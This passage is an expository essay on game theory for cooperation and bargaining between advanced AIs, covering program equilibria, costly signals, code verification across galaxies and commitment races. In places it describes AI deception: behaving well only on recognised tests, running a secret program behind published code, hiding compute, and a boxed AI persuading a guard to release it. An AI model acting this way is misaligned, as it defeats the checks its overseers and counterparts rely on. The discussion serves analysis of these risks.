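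Duclaux and colleagues also corrected the 2022 paper's analysis of a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch and colleagues thought this program would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. But in standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program will defect would also prove the "if" statement and make the program defect. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and with a large enough search limit the program defects against everyone. An agent that predicts the results of its own choices in this way can make a bad choice because of a valid proof. This is an example of functional decision theory's difficulty in saying what would follow if a fixed procedure gave a different answer.

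Another problem was whether PrudentBot could work with a limited search. Duclaux and colleagues built such a version, but whether it cooperates with FairBot, or with a copy of itself, depends on an unsolved question in logic. PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. FairBot does defect in that case, but only because its search for a proof fails. Proving that a search through proofs of up to k characters fails may take more than k characters, and nobody knows how many more. A computer has checked the proofs of all these results, so the remaining uncertainty comes from the open question.

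### Simulating the opponent

It may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. An agent can instead run its opponent's program and see what it does. But if each program starts by simulating the other, the simulated programs must run simulations of their own, and the process never ends.

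Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, a program in each chain of nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that move. If ε is 5%, each chain contains 20 program runs on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

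With ε at 5%, an opponent that always defects gets 2 points 5% of the time, or 0.1 on average, while one that always cooperates gets 1. An opponent that cooperates with probability p averages 0.1 + 0.9p points, so it does best by always cooperating. The simulating program loses only 0.05 points on average to an opponent that always defects.

This program and FairBot can also cooperate with each other, a possibility that *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines. If there is a proof that the simulating program will cooperate, FairBot cooperates, and so the simulating program cooperates whether or not it runs the simulation. Since a proof of its cooperation would guarantee that cooperation, Löb's theorem again implies that both programs cooperate. AIs from different makers might therefore cooperate even if one relies on proofs and the other on simulation.

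### Many outcomes can be stable

Readable code also makes outcomes other than cooperation possible. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. In a program game, a set of payoffs is possible in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. The players must be able to produce it by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, and it must give each player at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff that the others could hold it to.

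In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff is 0, because a player can guarantee at least that much by defecting. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, A always cooperates and B cooperates three-quarters of the time, which gives A 0.5 points and B 1.25. Each program follows this arrangement if the other program is the expected one, and otherwise defects. If A submits a different program, it gets at most 0.

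Likewise, in the earlier dispute over 100 units, any split that both AIs prefer to war can be a program equilibrium. But if each AI's program accepts no less than 60, they will fight, even though each can read the other's code. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot turn other games into bargaining problems without solving those problems. Readable code can make a deal trustworthy, but the AIs still have to choose the same deal, unless their programs can renegotiate when their demands clash.

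Duclaux and colleagues studied which equilibrium a population of programs might reach, using eight programs, including FairBot, in a prisoner's dilemma. The equilibria fell into three groups: full cooperation, full defection, and a mixture in which both players cooperated with probability 11/18. The researchers then simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common, and every population ended up fully cooperative. If the unsolved question about proof lengths has the opposite answer from the one they assumed, about 96% of populations do. These results are encouraging about trust, but they depend on which programs are in the starting population. They are also of little use for predicting how AIs would divide 100 units, because the prisoner's dilemma has an obvious fair outcome.

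Simulation becomes harder with three or more players. If each program simulates two others with probability 95%, every simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so the number grows without limit. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having each program decide at random, before it starts, how many levels of simulation to run. If all the programs have access to the same random numbers, they can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than its minimax payoff.

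Without shared random numbers, these programs can't sustain all of these outcomes. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects can grab 14, but if the other two both hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects at random three-quarters of the time. The other two programs each detect this only some of the time and often fail to hire lawyers together. The defector can then expect at least 10.6 pieces, so full cooperation isn't stable.

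### Whether real AIs could do this

Program games assume that each AI can read and understand the other's code. Today's most capable systems are neural networks, whose code is mostly a long list of numbers learned in training. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models by having them write short, readable programs to play for them, but this doesn't make the models themselves readable.

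*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) adapts the theory to learned systems. In its simplest model, each agent is a single number, and a higher number makes the agent more likely to cooperate. Each agent responds to its opponent's number γ times as strongly as to its own. The agents learn by adjusting their own numbers in whatever direction raises their own payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its opponent 2. If an agent starts near the midpoint and becomes slightly more cooperative, its opponent's cooperation rises by γ times as much. The agent therefore gains 2γ points for every point it gives up, so selfish learning leads towards cooperation if γ is above 1/2 and towards defection if it is below. Todorov and colleagues also tested neural networks that had to learn how strongly to respond to each other.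 Networks that started above the threshold learned to cooperate, but those that started with no response did not reliably do so. Transparency may therefore fail to produce cooperation unless designers build in some responsiveness from the start. The model also assumes that each agent has full access to its opponent's numbers, which real rivals might refuse to give.

An AI could have good reason to keep its code private, since publishing it might reveal flaws that a rival could attack. It could instead hand the decision about whether to cooperate to a small program that is safe to publish and easy to analyse. But then it would have to show that this program controlled the AI's actions.

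Partial information may be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only the probability that it faced each possible opponent. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. In one test, programs cooperated only if they assigned a probability of at least 80% to facing an opponent they would cooperate with under full transparency. When the information was based on how programs behaved, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 48%. With a required probability of 50%, programs could cooperate at 14% transparency, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These exact transparency levels apply only to the eight programs tested.

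It matters more whether the information reveals how the opponent will actually behave. Suppose A publishes FairBot's code but secretly runs a program that always defects. B's FairBot reads the published code, proves that this code would cooperate, and cooperates. A gets 2 points and B loses 1. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises over programs are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

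Testing an AI's behaviour doesn't fully solve this problem, because an AI that can tell tests from the real interaction could behave well only on the tests. Rivals would therefore need to check which code is running, which could be especially hard if they are light-years apart.

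## Proving one's intentions across great distances

Suppose that A, the paperclip AI on Earth, receives a message from B, the thumbtack AI in Andromeda, promising that B will never attack. This promise has the same weakness as Russia's warning in July 1914, because a hostile B would send it too. If A thought before the message arrived that there was an even chance B was peaceful, it should still think so afterwards.

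Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it takes the same small effort whether or not it is true. Cheap talk works when nobody would gain by lying, as when two civilisations need to agree on a radio frequency, but not when the sender would benefit from deceiving the receiver.

### Signals that a deceiver would not send

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how a signal can be credible even when some senders have a reason to lie. In his example, if studying is harder for less able workers, a degree can be evidence of ability even if the course teaches nothing useful. More generally, a signal separates honest senders from dishonest ones if the benefit of being believed outweighs the burden of sending it only for the honest.

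Suppose B can try to show A that it is peaceful by dismantling its long-range weapons. A hostile B would gain more from A's trust than a peaceful B would, because it could prepare a surprise attack, but it would also lose more by disarming.

| | Value of A's trust | Cost of disarming | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful B** | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| **Hostile B** | 50 | 60 | −10 |

Only a peaceful B disarms, so A can trust a B that does.

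A signal can use up a lot of resources and still fail to distinguish a peaceful sender from a hostile one. Suppose B tried to win A's trust by burning resources, and the display used up the same amount whether B was peaceful or hostile. A peaceful B would give up to 30 units for A's trust and a hostile B would give up to 50, so a hostile B would be willing to match any display that a peaceful one would make.

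*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it pays up front whatever happens later, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example because its public would punish its leaders. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s, when the United States needed to make distant commitments believable.

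Fearon's signals show that a state is willing to fight, but tied hands could also show that an AI is peaceful. Suppose B built a mechanism that would destroy 60 units of its own resources if it attacked. A peaceful B would lose almost nothing, while a hostile B would lose more by attacking than the 50 units it hoped to gain. But A has to know that the mechanism exists and that B can't switch it off. A could much more easily see an enormous bonfire from another galaxy, though a hostile B would also be willing to light one.

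### Ways to check on a stranger

The results about costly signals are mathematical and hold if their assumptions are true. Proposals for checking what a distant AI is really like are mostly speculation, and many appear in informal discussions such as the LessWrong thread *How could AIs see each other's source code?*

B could send A its source code. A could run the code in isolation to predict what B would do, then check the predictions against B's behaviour. But a hostile B could send the code of an honest program and imitate that program until an attack became worthwhile. The imitation would take some extra computation, so A might catch B by setting it a task and timing the answer, but A would have to know B's computing power very precisely. B could also cheat by hiding a relay station one light-day closer to A than B claimed to be, which would give it two extra days to work on its answer.

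B could also send a formal proof of what its code does. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* suggests that AI agents could share code safely in this way. Proofs work well for code that A will run on its own machines, but they don't establish what B is running on its own. One contributor to the LessWrong thread suggests that B could keep logs of its computation, with proofs that a particular program produced them. Even then, B might be running a second program in secret. The same contributor suggests using up B's spare computing power with puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. If B has 100 units of computing power and the agreed program needs 30, A would set puzzles that need the other 70. But if B secretly has 120 units, it has 20 left for scheming. If it has found a way to solve the puzzles with half the effort, it has 35 left even without hidden machines.

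A trusted hardware chip contains a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement of which program it is running. Rival AIs on Earth might accept such statements if both trusted the chip's manufacturer. To deceive its rival, an AI would have to extract the key, or run an honest program on the certified chip while acting through other machines. Civilisations in different galaxies have no manufacturer in common, so either one could make chips that sign anything it likes.

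A could instead send a probe to inspect B. Even at 99% of the speed of light, the probe would take just over 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and its report would take another 2.5 million to come back. The probe would have to act without instructions in territory B controlled. B could stage a peaceful scene for it, or capture it and send false reports in its name. Even an honest B might refuse to let it in, because a probe that could examine B's weapons closely might be able to sabotage them.

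A can observe B's large-scale activity without B's permission. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) points out that distant observers might notice humanity's radio leakage or city lights. If B left rich stars near its border untouched for 100 million years, it would be giving up resources, which is better evidence of its intentions than a promise. But a patient, hostile B might do the same until it was strong enough to attack. It might also hide some of its activity. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) mentions a proposal to conceal a planet by using lasers to replace the starlight it blocks when it passes in front of its star.

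B can also choose which evidence A sees. Suppose B sends a recording of a test that a peaceful AI always passes and a hostile one passes 10% of the time. If B could run only one test, a pass would raise A's confidence that B is peaceful from 50% to 91%. But if a hostile B can secretly run the test 20 times and send only a pass, it will get at least one pass 88% of the time. A's confidence should then rise only to 53%.

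A receiver's suspicion that the sender is withholding results can hurt the sender too. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more and choose which results to show. The paper proves that the sender always does worse than if it could rule out the extra experiments, provided that the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many the sender can run and that the sender can gain by picking among the results.

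### Building a successor together

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed that two AIs could build a third to pursue a weighted average of their goals, and then give it everything they own. This would merge their goals as a values handshake would, but neither AI would have to prove what code it was already running. Each would only need to check the new AI while they were building it, which Dai thought would be much easier.

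Dai compared this to the choice companies face between trading and merging. Trading partners have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts, while merged companies have to keep managers and staff working towards the company's goals. AIs that merged would avoid both problems if their successor really had the agreed goal. Dai suggested that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a singleton. This is a conjecture, and the comparison of how hard the two kinds of checking would be is informal.

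The obvious way for an AI to cheat is to keep some assets back. The AIs could partly prevent this by designing the successor to serve only the one that handed over its assets if the other did not. But one AI could still hand over most of its assets and hide a weapon. Some contributors to the LessWrong thread argue that this only recreates the original problem of trust. Others reply that the successor would be strong enough to outcompete whatever remained of the original AIs. That reply is convincing if the AI has hidden 5 units out of 100, but less so if those 5 units are enough for a decisive first strike.

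The two AIs must also agree on a design. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai noticed that two AIs that are rational by ordinary decision theory's standards may be unwilling to merge into a third AI that meets those standards, but willing to merge into one that doesn't. Dai took this as a sign that the usual definition of rationality might be too narrow.

Joint construction also needs a place that both sides can watch closely. Representatives of A and B could meet halfway between the galaxies after travelling for at least 1.25 million years. But the successor would then need a copy in each galaxy to take control of the assets there. Each side would have to trust that the distant copy had not changed or fallen under the other's control.

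### Waiting five million years for an answer

A message that reaches Earth from Andromeda today describes its sender as it was 2.5 million years ago. If the recipient replies with a question, the answer will arrive five million years later and will be 2.5 million years out of date. The recipient may also have changed by then.

If B has a one-in-a-million chance each year of changing its goals or losing power to something with different goals, then when its answer arrives, there is only about an 8% chance that B still has the goals it described. For that chance to be 90%, the annual risk would have to be about one in 24 million. A superintelligence might be far more stable, since it could store many copies of its goals and correct any errors. But it would have to prove that stability for itself and all its successors, so even a perfect check of its code on one day wouldn't be enough.

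Delay also makes it harder to respond to a broken promise. If B launched an attack fleet at 99% of the speed of light, A would see the launch only about 25,000 years before the fleet arrived. For the first 2.5 million years of the fleet's journey, B would still appear to be keeping its word.

An AI that didn't want to wait for verification could bind itself without it, which could start a commitment race. It could also try to predict the other side without communicating with it, as in acausal trade.

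Proving intentions is much easier for rivals on the same planet. Light can travel between any two points on Earth's surface in less than a tenth of a second, so two AIs could question each other repeatedly, time the answers and watch each other build a successor. Hidden hardware would still be a problem, but they could inspect each other before their information went out of date.

### The danger of opening the message

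Code sent as evidence of good intentions might be an attack. Hippke and Learned point out that a malicious message would be cheaper to send than battleships. People could print a short text or a simple image and study it on paper, but a longer message might be compressed, and reading it would then require a computer to run billions of the sender's instructions. Even a document written in TeX, a typesetting system that scientists use, is technically a program.

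Hippke and Learned imagine a message that contains an AI and offers access to a galactic library. People run the AI on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in exchange for 10% more computing power, then keeps trading. Eventually a guard with a dying child might agree to release it. If the chance of escape were 0.1% each year, the AI would have a 63% chance of escaping within 1,000 years.

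The argument that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty is informal and relies heavily on human weakness. It also concerns what happens when someone runs the code. A superintelligence might study a stranger's code without running it, or run only programs that came with a proof of safety. But such a proof could fail if the receiver's definition of "safe" or its understanding of its own hardware were flawed, and a more advanced sender might know of such a flaw.

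Even text without code can do harm. For example, a false claim that the Sun is about to explode could cause panic. Hippke and Learned still strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. They advise humanity to send only plain text, images and music in simple formats. That would be considerate, but the receiver would have only cheap talk from which to judge humanity's intentions.

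### Revealing only part of the truth

Honest AIs may also have secrets they can't safely share. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong. But the country also has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would discover which.

Suppose a sneak attack would gain the rival 10 units if it struck the right place and lose it 20 if it struck the wrong one. With even odds of guessing right, an attack would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 units on average, so the rival wouldn't attack. But it would attack if an inspection showed it where to strike. The strong country therefore refuses to be inspected, and if the rival thinks the country is probably weak, they go to war.

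DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that reveal a secret only if the other side's program will reveal its own secrets and keep to an agreed deal, which can include a promise not to attack any weak point the secret exposes. They prove that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others kept their secrets from it and tried to hold its payoff down. Private information therefore need not prevent an efficient deal, but many inefficient outcomes are also possible, as in other program games.

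They also design a version that simulates the other programs but occasionally reveals its secret and cooperates outright, much like the simulating program for the prisoner's dilemma. If it does this with probability 1%, nobody can gain more than about 2% of the game's highest payoff by switching to another program. The programs can't detect how deep they are in the chain of simulations, so a deceptive one can't cooperate only when it is being simulated.

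DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that the AIs would still have to verify each other's programs, and that reading an AI's code might expose its secrets. They suggest the AIs could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only what their programs had agreed to share. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. But both AIs would have to trust the box, and a deceptive AI could put in a copy that differed from itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton say no current AI system or human institution is transparent enough, or good enough at making conditional commitments, to meet their assumptions.

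Having evidence can even be a disadvantage. If B can prove its strength, A may take silence as weakness and press B to disclose. Once A knows exactly how strong B is, it can offer B the least that B would accept. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses situations in which an informed receiver would exploit the sender in this way. It proves that in some equilibria the sender does worse than if it had no evidence to disclose, and that in others it does almost as well as if it could have chosen in advance what the receiver would learn.

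## Commitment races

An AI that can't verify its rival's intentions could bind itself, for example by rewriting its code so that it will never accept less than a certain share, and leave the rival to adapt. But the rival can do the same. In a commitment race, each party gains by binding itself before it learns how the others have bound themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, set out the problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019).

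### Why binding oneself first pays

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both die. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. But if both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

A dispute over 100 units works the same way if war is bad enough. Suppose A and B would normally split the units evenly, but each can bind itself to fight unless it gets 60, and a war would destroy everything. In this table, A's payoff comes first.

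| | B stays flexible | B binds itself to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50 / 50 | 40 / 60 |
| **A binds itself to 60** | 60 / 40 | 0 / 0 |

If A stays flexible and learns that B has bound itself, A gives way, because 40 units are better than none.

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that care only about the consequences of what they do next. They don't care how a situation arose, so they treat a deliberate threat like any other fact about the world. Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards, because they give in to credible threats, and bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in. Concern for reputation usually restrains them, since giving in to one bully can attract others. But it may not when the stakes are very high or nobody else is watching.

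When two such agents meet, the one that binds itself first can largely dictate the terms. Each therefore wants to bind itself early, before it has had much time to think, even though they would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing.

Commitments made in ignorance can clash even if both sides mean well. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give. Years later they meet, discover the difference and fight an all-out war.

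Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B has already bound itself. Given the payoffs in the table, A expects 60 × (1 − p) units if it binds itself and 50 − 10p if it stays flexible, so binding itself is better when p is below 1/5. If each AI puts the probability at 10%, each expects 54 units from binding itself and 49 from staying flexible, so both bind themselves and get nothing.

Accurate beliefs would reduce the danger but not remove it. The game has an equilibrium in which each AI binds itself with probability 1/5 and knows that the other does too. War then breaks out 4% of the time, and each AI expects 48 units, less than the 50 it would get if neither could bind itself. Binding is more attractive when war is milder. If war left each side with 30 units, binding would be worthwhile whenever p was below 1/2.

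### What it means to be first

The advantage in a commitment race depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, rather than the order in which they commit. If A commits on Monday and B commits on Tuesday without knowing that A has, A gains nothing by committing first. But B might yield to a commitment that A hasn't made yet if B can predict that A will make it.

Studying a rival can be a disadvantage. An AI that looks closely at its rival may discover that the rival has made a commitment and feel compelled to yield to it. An AI that hasn't looked can't be influenced this way, so both AIs have a reason to commit before thinking much about each other. Pretending to be committed won't work if the other AI can predict the bluffer's reasoning.

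A driver in a game of Chicken could respond by wearing a blindfold. The other driver would then gain nothing by throwing out the steering wheel, because the blindfolded driver wouldn't see it. But wearing a blindfold is also a commitment, since it means acting on one's earlier expectations whatever the other driver does. If both drivers wear one, they are back in the original game and can still crash.

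Distance can prevent two AIs from seeing each other's commitments before making their own. Light takes about 2.5 million years to travel between Earth and Andromeda, so if an AI in each place binds itself within a shorter interval than that, neither can have seen the other's commitment first.

Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. If an AI becomes updateless today, it binds itself to act on today's beliefs in every situation it will ever face, including situations it hasn't imagined. Suppose it thinks today that nearly all rivals would give in to a demand for 60 units. It might then make that demand of everyone, and go to war even with a rival it knows will never yield.

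Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless after first hearing of the idea, and was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Children can't bind themselves to carry out such threats, but an AI that can edit its own code might.

### Two demands for 60 units

A race can go wrong even when each AI can eventually verify what the other has done. Suppose each AI can build a successor to negotiate on its behalf and lock that successor into demanding 60 of the 100 units. Inspecting the other side's successor takes a week. A locks in its demand on Monday and B on Wednesday. When the inspections finish, each AI finds that the other has also demanded 60. The demands total 120 units, and neither successor can back down.

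An escape clause may not solve this problem. With one, A's successor could demand 60 units unless B has made an incompatible commitment. But if B learns of the clause, it can demand 60 and be confident that A will back down. A may foresee this and leave the clause out. Choosing whether to include it is another game of Chicken, because only an AI with the clause can back down.

Faster inspection would help by shortening the period in which each AI can commit without knowing what the other has done. But better verification also makes threats more credible. An AI that can use its readable code to prove it will keep a deal could also use it to prove that it will start a war if it doesn't get 60 units.

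Costly fights are fairly rare in human society today, but that may not be true among AIs. Kokotajlo argues that people can't make lifelong commitments at will, whereas an AI might only have to change its code. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against than people, and may care less about their reputations. And people do threaten and fight each other, especially where no authority can stop them.

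### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

A superintelligence could also discourage rivals from racing to make unfair demands by refusing such demands some of the time, often enough that rivals don't expect to gain by making them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop functional decision theory, suggests this as a compromise between always giving in, which invites more demands, and never giving in, which may lead to many wars.

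Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, B thinks an even split is fair, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If A demands 60, B accepts with a probability just below 5/6, so A expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50 units. For any demand above 50, B keeps the probability just below 50 divided by the demand, so it would accept a demand for 80 with a probability just below 5/8. When A demands 60, B expects about 33 units, which is less than the 40 it would get by giving in. But if A knew that B would always give in, A would have an incentive to demand 60.

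The more a clash would hurt the side making a threat, the less often the other side has to refuse in order to make the threat not worthwhile. Suppose that in Chicken a driver gets 5 points for holding firm while the other swerves, loses 1 for swerving alone and loses 100 in a crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 points on average. If the first driver has thrown out the steering wheel, the second can swerve 97% of the time and the first still expects only 1.85 points, less than from the coin toss. The second driver needs to know how bad a crash would be for the first to calculate this percentage, so an AI that knew nothing about its rival's payoffs couldn't work out how often to refuse.

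The method often makes talks fail when the parties sincerely disagree about what is fair. In the earlier case, A demands 66.7 units and B thinks A deserves 50, so talks fail more than a quarter of the time. If B makes the demand instead, it asks for 50 units when A thinks B deserves 33.3. A must then accept with a probability below 2/3, so talks fail more than a third of the time.

Yudkowsky has also proposed a way to reduce this loss, discussed in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023). Each side accepts less than it considers fair, as long as the other side also gets less than the first side thinks it deserves. B could accept a deal that gives A less than 50 units, and A could accept one that gives B less than 33.3. They could settle on 49 for A and 33 for B, wasting the other 18. Neither side can gain by exaggerating what it deserves,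 because the other side's view of fairness limits what it can get.

Both sides would have to agree to use this procedure, and DiGiovanni explains why one might refuse. Suppose A is confident that B will back down to avoid a ruinous war. If the procedure removed the risk of war, B might make a larger demand, so A could prefer to keep the risk. B could promise not to demand more, but A would have to verify what B would have demanded without the procedure.

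### Would superintelligences see the trap?

Yudkowsky doubts that highly capable agents would get into commitment races. Committing to an unfair demand benefits the agent making it only if the other side gives in often enough, and capable agents could refuse often enough to remove that benefit. He had earlier doubted that two superintelligences that understood each other would have to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and he expects them to find a way out of commitment races too.

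The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as DiGiovanni points out, players in a prisoner's dilemma only need a way to trust each other, while those in a bargaining problem want different outcomes. Players who can solve the first kind of problem may not be able to solve the second.

DiGiovanni's main objection is that a policy of refusing unfair demands deters A only if A expects it before making a commitment. If A has already bound itself to demand 60 because it believed B would probably give way, B's policy comes too late, and war breaks out just over a sixth of the time. B can't assume that A chose its policy in response to B's, because B deliberately avoided choosing its own in response to A's.

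The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar danger in 1984. Two people share a desert island, and one has a bomb that could destroy it. The bomb's owner has become someone who always carries out threats, and uses the bomb to enslave the other. The slave escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats. This works until the owner briefly forgets about the change and threatens the former slave to get a coconut. The former slave refuses, and the owner sets off the bomb, killing them both.

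The problem would disappear if all capable AIs reasoned the same way and knew it. Each could then expect the others to make fair demands and refuse unfair ones. DiGiovanni doubts they would be so alike. Two AIs can accept the same decision theory but describe a situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. The best way to bargain also depends on who the other party is, so AIs with different histories could learn different methods. And an AI may have to make important commitments before it becomes very capable.

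Greater intelligence might not help much, because the other side would be more intelligent too. A better Go program beats human players more easily, but is no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Smarter AIs would be better at finding fair agreements, and also at finding ways to get a little more than their share.

Despite these objections, DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. Aggressive demands are usually riskier than fair ones, because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand. In the table, binding oneself to 60 is a bad bet if more than a fifth of potential rivals will hold firm. Evolution also tends to favour a preference for equal treatment, so many agents an AI might meet could resist exploitation. But some AIs might have unusual values, or so little to lose that they would accept a high risk of war. The argument that refusal deters unfair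 demands is sound when the other side learns of the refusal in time. How often that would happen, and how many AIs would gamble anyway, are open questions.

### Can updateless agents afford to wait?

Some people argue that updateless AIs would not need to rush into commitments. An updateless AI can work out at any time what it would have wanted to commit to earlier, and then act on that. It could therefore keep learning and still get the benefits of an early commitment.

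DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent some careless mistakes, if the AI can really reason this way and convince others that it does. Suppose an AI would have fought over the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution only because it had never thought of it. Once it learned about the solution, it could do what a better-informed version of its earlier self would have chosen.

But this doesn't help when an AI has a reason to ignore what it learns. Suppose A discovers that B has bound itself to demand 60 units. A's earlier self might have wanted A to ignore such discoveries, so that B couldn't gain from the commitment. If B reasons the same way about A, the two are back to playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves. Each holds firm if it originally believed the other would probably give way, and that belief may have been wrong.

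Yudkowsky objects that updateless agents don't have to avoid information, because they respond to whatever they learn as their earlier selves would have wanted. This is correct, but it leaves open which information should change their behaviour. If agent A lets its demand depend on whether agent B will yield, A can avoid a war with a stubborn B, but it also gives B a reason to be stubborn. A can't solve this by learning everything first and then choosing which facts to ignore, because that choice would depend on the facts.

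A therefore has to draw the line in advance, using the beliefs it has at the time. An AI with different beliefs may draw it somewhere else, and being updateless doesn't give the two AIs a way to draw compatible lines.

It is also unclear which kind of AI would do better over time. An AI that stakes everything on its early beliefs is like a gambler who bets a whole fortune whenever the odds look good. It might win a great deal on average and still be likely to go broke. But an AI that always adapts to its rivals might lose most of its resources to those that exploit its flexibility.

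### Commitments that can be withdrawn

Another proposal, the boomerang protocol, would give AIs a chance to reconsider their commitments. They would register each one on a shared system that records the time and makes the commitment binding only after a fixed delay. In Chicken, this would be like throwing out a steering wheel that comes back once, so the driver can catch it.

Suppose the delay is one minute. A registers a demand for 60 units, and B registers the same demand a second later without having seen A's. Before the minute is up, each submits a sealed decision to keep its demand or withdraw it. Only B may make its decision depend on A's, because B registered second. B chooses to withdraw if A keeps its demand. A keeps it, so A gets 60 units, B gets 40, and they avoid a war.

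Sealing the decisions prevents a second race, in which both sides would hurry to prove early that they will keep their demands. The protocol therefore allows anyone who learns a decision too soon to cancel the commitment. Another rule lets the parties negotiate during the delay and replace a hasty outcome with one they both prefer.

B could still keep its demand and hope that A withdraws. A more serious problem is that an AI could bind itself outside the protocol and gain an advantage over those that wait. The other participants could punish it, but each would prefer to leave that burden to another. The AIs might find it easiest to agree on the system early, before any of them knew who would benefit from a race without rules.

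The protocol could work for rivals on Earth, who can exchange messages almost instantly. The delay would have to exceed 2.5 million years for an AI on Earth and one in Andromeda to see each other's demands before their own became final. Agents with no causal contact couldn't use the protocol at all.

### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an AI need not rush to commit, as long as it does so before modeling its rival. It can spend as long as it likes studying bargaining in general, commit to a moderate demand, and only then find out what its rival has done. Threats its rival makes in the meantime can't influence it, because it doesn't know about them. If both AIs do this, each has a reason to choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with the other's.

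This assumes that an AI can think about bargaining without accidentally predicting what its rival will do. The author soon became less sure of that assumption, and within days reported a potentially fatal flaw.

The flaw is that an AI could improve its policy by adding an exception. It could give way to a rival that had bound itself to an extreme demand before realising that the exception existed. This would save the AI from some wars without encouraging anyone to exploit it, since the exception excludes rivals that knew about it. But if many AIs reason like this, an agent that binds itself without thinking about them will do well, which restarts the race to commit in ignorance.

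One reader replied that refusing extreme demands could still discourage them. If most agents with extreme demands had made themselves stubborn in the hope of gain, others would learn to suspect all of them and refuse their demands. The author found this plausible, because even a simple agent might predict part of a more complex agent's reasoning, but was no longer confident that commitment races would end fairly.

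The post also includes a rule for limiting the damage when demands clash, which the author thinks might still work. Suppose both AIs demand 51 of 100 units. Each first reduces the other to the 49 units left by its own demand. It then destroys another half unit of the other's share for every unit by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 units, and the small clash doesn't escalate into a war.

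The second step is meant to discourage reckless demands. Without it, an AI facing a demand for 51 units would end up with 49 whether it had asked for 49 or 70, so it might as well ask for 70 and hope the other side wanted only 30. If both sides apply the full rule, asking for 70 leaves it with 28.

The rule works less well when the demands are far from compatible. If both AIs demand 60 units, each ends up with 20, and if both demand two-thirds of the total, they destroy everything. In the dispute where A thinks it deserves 66.7 units and B thinks it deserves 50, A would get about 33 and B about 17. They would avoid all-out war but still destroy half of the total.

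## Agreements that make conflict less costly without settling who gets what

Two AIs that have each locked in a demand for 60 of 100 units can't both get that much, but they can agree to make a clash less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, the AIs could keep their demands but settle any clash by a lottery in which each side's chance of winning matches its chance of winning a war. If a war would destroy 20 units and the odds are even, each side expects 50 units from the lottery and 40 from fighting.

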